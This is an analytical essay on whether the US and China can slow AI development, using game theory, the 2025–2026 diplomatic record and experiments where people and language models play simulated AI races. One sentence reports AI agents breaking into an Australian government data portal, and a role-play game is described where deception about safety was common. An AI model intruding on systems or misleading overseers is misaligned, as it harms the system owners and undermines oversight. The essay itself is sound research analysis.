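A crackdown on distillation would mainly hit Chinese companies, so asking whether American companies can slow down together also means asking what the two governments want. There is a precedent from the nuclear arms race, when a psychologist asked politicians how they ranked the outcomes and how they thought the other side ranked them.

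### The perceptual dilemma

Scott Plous doubted that the arms race was a prisoner's dilemma. For *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985), he used survey data from the United States Senate. On the Soviet side he relied on "surrogate Soviet political elites", people who stood in for the leadership, and he also reviewed what both governments had declared in public. He concluded that a different model might fit better, which he called a perceptual dilemma. In it, each side:

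- likes joint arms reductions best
- likes disarming alone least
- believes that the other side would most like to arm alone.

The first two are the preferences of a stag hunt. The third is a mistake, and it is enough to cause an arms race. Suppose both sides have the payoffs of Matrix 2 (R 6, T 5, P 3, S 1), but each thinks the other has those of Matrix 1, the prisoner's dilemma. Each expects the other to race, so both race and get 3 instead of 6.

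Their conduct then seems to confirm the mistake. Suppose A is 80 per cent sure that B always races, and then sees B race. A stag hunter who expected A to race would also have raced, so A should stay 80 per cent sure. But if A thinks its own good intentions are obvious, it may assume that a stag hunter would have raced only 40 per cent of the time, and so become 91 per cent sure that B always races.

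Friendly gestures should work better on a rival that competes because of a mistaken belief about the other side than on one that is really tempted to take advantage. Plous (1987) tested this experimentally in a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*. He compared a strategy of keeping to the status quo with one of disarmament initiatives in two games, the perceptual dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma. The status quo strategy kept people competing in both games, while the initiatives drew significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma.

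The surveys are weaker evidence than the experiment. A politician risks nothing by calling joint disarmament the best outcome, and it sounds better than wanting to arm alone. People who describe themselves generously also tend to describe their enemies harshly, so two states in a real prisoner's dilemma might give the same answers that Plous took as signs of a perceptual dilemma. The Soviet stand-ins may not have thought like the Politburo. A senator could also sincerely rank complete, verified disarmament first and still vote against every treaty on offer.

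Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, accepts that both sides' preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argues that the perceptual dilemma had become the more accurate model. Both sides' conduct near the end fits that view. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty, though the Soviet Union was also close to collapse and could hardly afford to keep racing. If Evangelista is right that the 1955 talks were a deadlock, the two rivals may have played three different games in four decades.

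### What the American record allows

Governments can agree on many things about AI without agreeing to slow its development.

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race* and opens with a statement by President Donald Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Trump replied that the United States could not stop without handing the lead to China, according to the World Journal editorial *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*. Trump was claiming that the United States does better if both countries race (P) than if it stops alone (S). This ranking rules out harmony and chicken but is consistent with the other three games.

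Other remarks suggest what the United States would do if China held back. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins," as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that the United States must stay ahead. A government that valued first place this much would probably use a Chinese pause to extend its lead, which puts T above R. But Bessent also defended the lead as protection against dangerous Chinese models. If that were the only reason to stay ahead, the United States would no longer need its lead once China verifiably stopped building such models, and its preferences could turn out to be those of a stag hunt.

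It is also doubtful that Trump would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". On speed, these preferences are close to those of a deadlock.

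Trump complicated this the next day, 20 November, when he announced that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Guardrails that did not slow development would be consistent with a deadlock, but a limit on the riskiest kinds of development would be the first real sign that his government ranks R above P.

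Trump believes the United States leads "by a lot". In the example from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a leader with a big enough advantage pauses even if its rival races. A president who believes he has such a lead and still refuses to slow down probably thinks the danger is small. If he is wrong about the danger, an honest adviser could correct him.

American chip policy is harder to interpret. Any state that expects a race would like to slow its rival, so export controls fit a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock equally well. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened them again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Yet China may still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Selling such chips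 to a rival is odd if the winner takes everything. Trump justified the sales by saying that China would otherwise make its own chips. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured sales and Bessent has been more hawkish, so the American ranking of outcomes may depend partly on who is advising the president.

### What the Chinese record allows

Xi has spoken more directly about the danger. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, he warned about the risk of losing control, according to the World Journal editorial. He wanted developers and governments to monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour, keep people in control and write international rules. He asked for human control again at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Both men repeated their positions in November,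 according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

If Xi means this, he ranks R above P, at least for the most dangerous systems. But a country that is behind also has reason to favor international rules because they might constrain the country ahead more. His appeals also don't commit him to anything until someone accepts them.

The Chinese response to an actual proposal was cooler. The World Journal editorial says that China rejected the slowdown in official settings as a way for American AI giants to gain time. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "Development is paramount". Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. Both remarks come from The Free Press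 Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Its headline is too strong, because the speakers are advisers and academics who do not speak for the government. Gao would still restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This restriction is much narrower than a general slowdown, but it would cover some of the self-improving systems that worry Amodei most.

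China's main AI programme focuses on the use of AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. In the RAND model, a focus on use raises the value of second place. If first place is worth 10, second place is worth 9, and a restrained country has a 25 per cent chance of coming first, the gain from racing is only 0.25. A shared harm greater than 0.25 would then remove the offensive reason to race. However, export controls may partly explain China's emphasis on use, because a country short of chips has to concentrate on what it can do with few of them. Its preferences might look different if it had plenty.

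| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Race if the other races (P > S)? | Yes, on Trump's own argument | Probably |
| Race if the other holds back (T > R)? | Probably, unless the lead is wanted only for defence | Unknown |
| Joint slowdown better than joint race (R > P)? | Doubtful | Possibly for the most dangerous systems, doubtful for AI in general |
| Games excluded | Harmony, chicken | Probably harmony and chicken |
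| Games left | Deadlock or prisoner's dilemma, with stag hunt less likely | Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma or deadlock |

### A dialogue that leaves speed alone

In September 2026 Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first official talks between the two countries on AI under this administration. After the summit that followed, each government published its own account of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical except for the name they use for the technology. In them, the governments promise a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

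Both countries would gain from the channel even while racing. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government data portal in 2026. If something similar happened to a Chinese power company, Washington would badly want to convince Beijing that it was not an attack. An agreement on such a channel is therefore consistent with any of the five games over speed.

Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation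 and competition* (2026).

After Shenzhen, Bessent announced a further understanding, that people should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA did not find the new understanding in any of the written statements, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. Here the two sides may really be tempted to race. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. If machines decide faster than officers, a side that secretly removed officers from these decisions could gain an advantage over one that kept them, and a promise without inspection would do little to prevent that.

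The two sides scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In December The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Just before the summit, China had threatened countermeasures against the new chip restrictions, The Straits Times reports in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The same article also reports that the meeting brought promises of more cooperation on AI.

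Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He reasoned that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a joint race is also hardest to avoid under those conditions.

### Is this another perceptual dilemma?

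Suspicion is common on both sides. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo by Trump's science adviser accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. Before the September talks, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the race. In *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), China Daily complained that the United States was urging cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China.

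But a perceptual dilemma requires each side to misread the other, and Chinese officials seem to read Washington's stated preferences correctly on the main question. When they conclude that the United States wants to stay ahead, they are repeating what American officials say. They may be wrong about details. For instance, if a slowdown were an American trick, it would be hard to explain why the American president rejected it and why the companies proposed limits that would slow their own best models.

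The American reading of China is more open to doubt. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence in the way American politicians describe. China's emphasis on putting AI to use supports his view. But a country with a controlled press could easily hide an ambitious project, and a government can pursue adoption and superintelligence at the same time.

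If only the United States misreads the other side, correcting its mistake will slow the race only if the United States has stag hunt preferences, meaning that it would rather pause along with China than race ahead alone. The United States would probably not follow a Chinese pause.

Mistakes about intentions can still make a race more dangerous. Jervis (1988) feared that leaders might mistake a dangerous policy for a safe one. He also feared that, late in a serious conflict, they might see war as inevitable and striking first as the only way to limit the damage. This matters for AI if either state believes that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage.

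### The public may rank the outcomes differently

Americans seem more cautious than their president. In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,000 adults whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Eighty per cent agreed, and 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 adults, published in October 2025, 64 per cent said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it.

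Gallup's question did not mention China. Respondents who accepted slower development may have assumed that China would slow down too (R above P), or may have accepted it whatever China did (S above P). Only the second group would support a pause by the United States alone. A useful poll would describe all four outcomes and ask people to rank them, as Plous's framework suggests. It would also ask how they think the Chinese government ranks them.

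In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The Chinese sample came from an online panel, which overrepresents wealthier, better-educated people in cities. The question was about products and services, so the answers do not show whether Chinese people want a race to build more powerful systems.

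Voters have more ways to punish an American leader than a Chinese one. In the 2026 midterm elections, voters of both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres, according to KJZZ, but Trump continued to promote construction. People can also oppose a noisy data centre nearby without wanting AI research to slow down, although enough opposition could slow it anyway.

### Can talk of a race start one?

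In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. It could encourage developers to neglect safety, make cooperation look naive, and eventually start a real race.

In a stag hunt this can happen through beliefs alone. Suppose China has the payoffs of Matrix 2, sees a 25 per cent chance that the United States will race no matter what, and is otherwise 90 per cent confident of American restraint. Its overall confidence in American restraint is then 67.5 per cent, just above the two-thirds it needs to hold back itself. If a speech about dominance raised the chance that the United States will always race from 25 to 30 per cent, China's overall confidence would fall to 63 per cent and it would race.

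Rhetoric can also change the payoffs. A president who has told voters that "whoever wins SI wins" will look weak if he then agrees to slow down. If that embarrassment lowers his payoff by 1.5 whenever he shows restraint, R in Matrix 2 falls from 6 to 4.5, below the T of 5. For him, the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, and Chinese restraint would no longer be enough to persuade him to slow down.

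The American "missile gap" shows how hard it is to undo such talk. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Kennedy had the true figure, but by then the arms programme had supporters and purposes that did not depend on the gap.

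The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, though competition could still lead armed forces to field systems they had not tested enough. His objection has lost some force now that the largest spenders are companies and the governments openly speak of winning. Race rhetoric is also partly an effect of competition, so avoiding it would not remove the reasons to race.

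The name people give the race also matters. The World Journal editorial calls the contest between the United States and China a prisoner's dilemma, saying neither side will slow down without a guarantee that the other won't exploit it. It recommends minimal trust and tacit understandings, beginning with the widely shared wish to keep AI away from biological and chemical weapons. This is sensible advice for a stag hunt, but trust would achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so a reader who took the label seriously might give up on the remedy.

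### What verification would add

Inspections let each side see what the other is doing and respond before it has lost, whereas a truthful report of preferences shows what the other would like to do. Suppose inspectors have some chance of catching a secret racer early. If they catch it, the other side starts to race too, and both get P. If they don't, the racer gets T and the side that held back gets S. The table applies this to three of the example matrices.

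| Chance of early detection | Matrix 1 | Matrix 2 | Matrix 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt, threshold 0.67 | Both race |
| 60% | Stag hunt, threshold 0.80 | Stag hunt, threshold 0.27 | Both race |
| 80% | Stag hunt, threshold 0.40 | Stag hunt, threshold 0.13 | Both race |

In Matrix 1, inspection makes racing alone less profitable, which no report about the rival could do. The game changes once detection is more likely than not. Inspection also reduces the trust each side needs in Matrix 2, but it changes nothing in Matrix 4, the deadlock.

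Much therefore depends on whether the American government is in a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma. In a deadlock, evidence about the danger has to come before inspections. Inspections could be worth more than any number of assurances from Xi if the government is in a prisoner's dilemma.

Neither government has yet proposed a limit on speed that inspectors could check. The chip restrictions may also make future inspection harder. An American regulator can find out roughly how many Nvidia chips a Chinese company has bought, but the United States will have no sales records for chips that China makes itself. Bessent says China is ordering few H200s while it tries to build its own chip industry.

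## How do people and AI models behave in simulated AI races?

In a simulated AI race, researchers can set the payoffs and observe how people or AI models respond. They cannot do this with the real rivalry between the United States and China, which nobody can rerun with a smaller prize or better inspections. However, simulations cannot show which payoffs real companies and governments face.

### Role-playing the race

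Early simulations were open-ended. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players formed four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team divided its research effort and chose up to two policy actions without knowing the others' choices. Teams could choose almost any policy action, and a facilitator decided its outcome.

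The companies usually raced, and they often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Teams tended to form an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Teams rarely agreed to slow down unless a government took charge, and even then deception was common.

The attacks fit Katzke and Futerman's argument that winning a race could bring war. But a player who starts an imaginary war risks nothing, so attacks may be more common in the game than in reality. The evidence also depends heavily on three people who helped to design the game, judged its outcomes and wrote about it. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most sessions included people who worked on AI or were training to, and one purpose of the game was to raise awareness of catastrophic risk.

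The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's tabletop exercises, in which teams secretly sabotaged each other, provide similar evidence. More recent experiments have fixed rules and payoffs, so researchers can compare what players did with what the game rewarded.

### A race with known payoffs

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 340 people recruited online completed a race between two companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

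Unsafe development could also cause a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned in the race, but only if the player won or tied. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

In a single round, the payoffs were T 2.4, P 2, R 1 and S 0.6, which is a deadlock. But these amounts are small next to the prize, so the payoffs over the whole race matter more. Two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 points each, which is half the prize plus one point for each of nine rounds. Two players who always chose unsafe development could expect 68 points each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. So joint safety was better only if the maximum risk was above about 13 per cent.

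The table shows the expected payoffs if each player makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt, threshold 0.68 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt, threshold 0.03 |

By this comparison, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 per cent, and none of the three groups played in that range.

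But players could also mix safe and unsafe choices. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who makes one unsafe choice has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Against a rival who is always safe, that one choice wins the race by half a step and raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to 99, while the rival expects 8.6. If both make one unsafe choice in the same round, they tie and expect 54 each. The choice between no unsafe rounds and one is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, although the choice between none and nine is a stag hunt. AI companies could face the same temptation, since they can skip one safety test without giving up on safety altogether.

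A rival who sees an unsafe choice can respond to it. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four rules: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one after opening safely and the other after opening unsafely. Two players who are always safe are never in equilibrium, because either could gain by opening with one unsafe choice. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to open safely and then copy each other. At 10 and 60 per cent, both players are unsafe from start to finish in every equilibrium.

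### What people did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, people in both groups chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, the rate was 64 per cent, a modest but statistically significant difference.

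The first result is surprising given the thresholds in the table. To choose always safe over always unsafe, someone would need to be 68 per cent confident that the rival would play safe at the lower risk, but only 3 per cent confident at the higher one. The temptation to take one unsafe step explains some unsafe choices at the 90 per cent risk, but probably not why people made them in more than half of all rounds.

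The clearest other pattern was that people tended to match their rival. In the fullest model, among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. People in a stag hunt would match each other, but so would people who use reciprocity to sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. However, in another analysis, which allowed each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play, the association was about half as strong and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

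The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. Falling behind was associated with unsafe choices mainly after a round in which both players had chosen safely. This result was barely significant when the model included each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were more likely to make another.

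The rules also made risk-taking more attractive to players who were behind than it would be to real companies. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payoff for unsafe development at no risk. A real company that cuts corners can have an accident even if it finishes second.

The risk in this experiment was private, so it worked like liability rather than a shared harm. A setback left a player with nothing from the race, which is only slightly worse than the 5.4 points for staying safe and losing to an unsafe rival. The experiment therefore can't show how people would behave if catastrophe were many times worse than defeat, the condition that makes the LessWrong model a stag hunt at low levels of risk.

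### The same race between language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player race to seven language models, each playing against itself. They compared the first five rounds with those of the people in the original experiment:

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
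| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people but responded to different things. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice, but a weak predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's. People also differed more from one another. When Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into 11 common patterns, they found all 11 among people, but 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three patterns and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. A simulation that used copies of one model to represent a whole industry would therefore miss much of the variety in how people play.

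Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk, 10 per cent, and almost never at the highest, 90 per cent. This is close to the best strategy given the payoffs for the whole race, because the game is a deadlock at 10 per cent and players need very little trust in each other to play safe at 90 per cent. GPT-5-nano was mostly safe even at 10 per cent, where two copies of it would have earned slightly more by always being unsafe.

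These choices do not show that the models had worked out the payoffs. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 per cent of the time. The seven models in the comparison may understand the race far better, but the study does not establish this.

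Pham and colleagues told models that the company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold. Compared with the most cautious description, the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. An AI model giving strategic advice might therefore tell a company to race largely because the company described its leaders as bold.

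Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played races with more than two companies:

| | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies, but this is weak evidence against the idea that restraint is harder in a larger group. Each figure comes from only 30 races, and adding companies also changed the payoffs. By the study's formulas, everyone does better by always being safe once the maximum risk exceeds 13 per cent with two companies, 20 per cent with three and 33 per cent with five. Pham and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the effect of group size.

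The results for GPT-5-nano also show that a company's position can be misleading. Without a described character, the model made unsafe choices 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it led. With the boldest characters, it made them 50 per cent of the time when it was last and 63 per cent when it led. The order probably reversed because unsafe choices move a company forward, so companies that make many of them tend to become leaders.

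### Is advice to restrain good advice?

In these races, the models acted as the companies. In GT-HarmBench, discussed earlier for its games of chicken, models instead advise one side in a single encounter. In one scenario, the defence minister of a medium-sized state must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended speeding up, and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended accepting the limits.

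Across all the scenarios, the models chose the action that was best for both sides combined 61 per cent of the time. They always or almost always did so when the two sides' interests did not conflict, and 80 per cent of the time when the sides only had to pick the same option. When the sides wanted to match but preferred different options, the figure fell to 47 per cent. The next table gives the results for three of the models in the three games that matter most here. The last column shows what would serve the side that asked.

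| Game | Average | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3 8B | Advice that serves one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% | 59% | 27% | Race |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 70% | 31% | 85% | Restrain if confident enough in the rival |
| Chicken | 77% | 92% | 91% | 36% | Restrain if the rival will probably race |

Scoring models on the two sides' total welfare suits a benchmark about harm to society, but a model that recommends restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the dominant strategy, is usually failing its principal. The prisoner's dilemma label also fits the payoffs in these stories. Cobben and colleagues checked the payoffs assigned to the outcomes, and 99.7 per cent of all scenarios had the ordering that defines their game.

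There are three possible defences of the advice to restrain:

- **The principal may care about more than the listed payoffs.** The minister's story mentions moral costs and a public that fears uncontrollable weapons. If the minister cares about these more than the assigned payoffs suggest, the real game may be a stag hunt.
- **The rival may be asking the same model.** Two copies that always give the same advice can produce joint restraint, but the adviser would need to know that the rival was using the same model and would follow its advice. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of socially best choices fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the cost.
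- **The model may have duties to other people.** It could reasonably refuse to help with a plan that would cause mass deaths, even if the plan served its principal. It should then say that this is its reason, because telling the principal that restraint is in its own interest would be false.

An honest adviser who was allowed to explain could recommend speeding up for now while seeking a treaty with inspections. The benchmark requires a choice between two actions, so a model gets no credit for this answer.

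In the stag hunt, restraint can serve the side a model advises, yet five of the 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, recommended it less often there than in the prisoner's dilemma. An adviser that understood the difference and served one side would recommend restraint more often in the stag hunt. GPT-5.2's low score in the stag hunt could still reflect justified caution, because the benchmark counts racing as wrong no matter how confident a side would need to be that the other will also hold back.

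Qwen3 8B usually recommended racing in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, and restraint in the stag hunt. This is closer to what a loyal adviser would recommend if it trusted the rival to show restraint. The pattern may be an accident, since Qwen3 8B is a small model, but its overall score of 48 per cent shows how the benchmark can penalise advice that serves one side.

### How wording changes the advice

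The way a game is described can also change the models' advice. Adding numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories reduced the share of socially best choices by about 11 percentage points. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose to race in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas.

The models may have been right to respond to moral considerations that were in the story but not in the numbers. But a manager who describes a rivalry in prose and an analyst who enters it as a table could get opposite recommendations from the same model, without either noticing. A company could check for this by asking the model in both forms and having it explain any difference.

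Cobben and colleagues also tested descriptions of institutions that might help the two sides cooperate. The most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side, which raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points across six models. Messages between the sides and binding contracts also helped on average, but in chicken they led both sides to race more often. This happened in 6 per cent of cases with neither, 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts, because models often chose to race when told the other side would give way.
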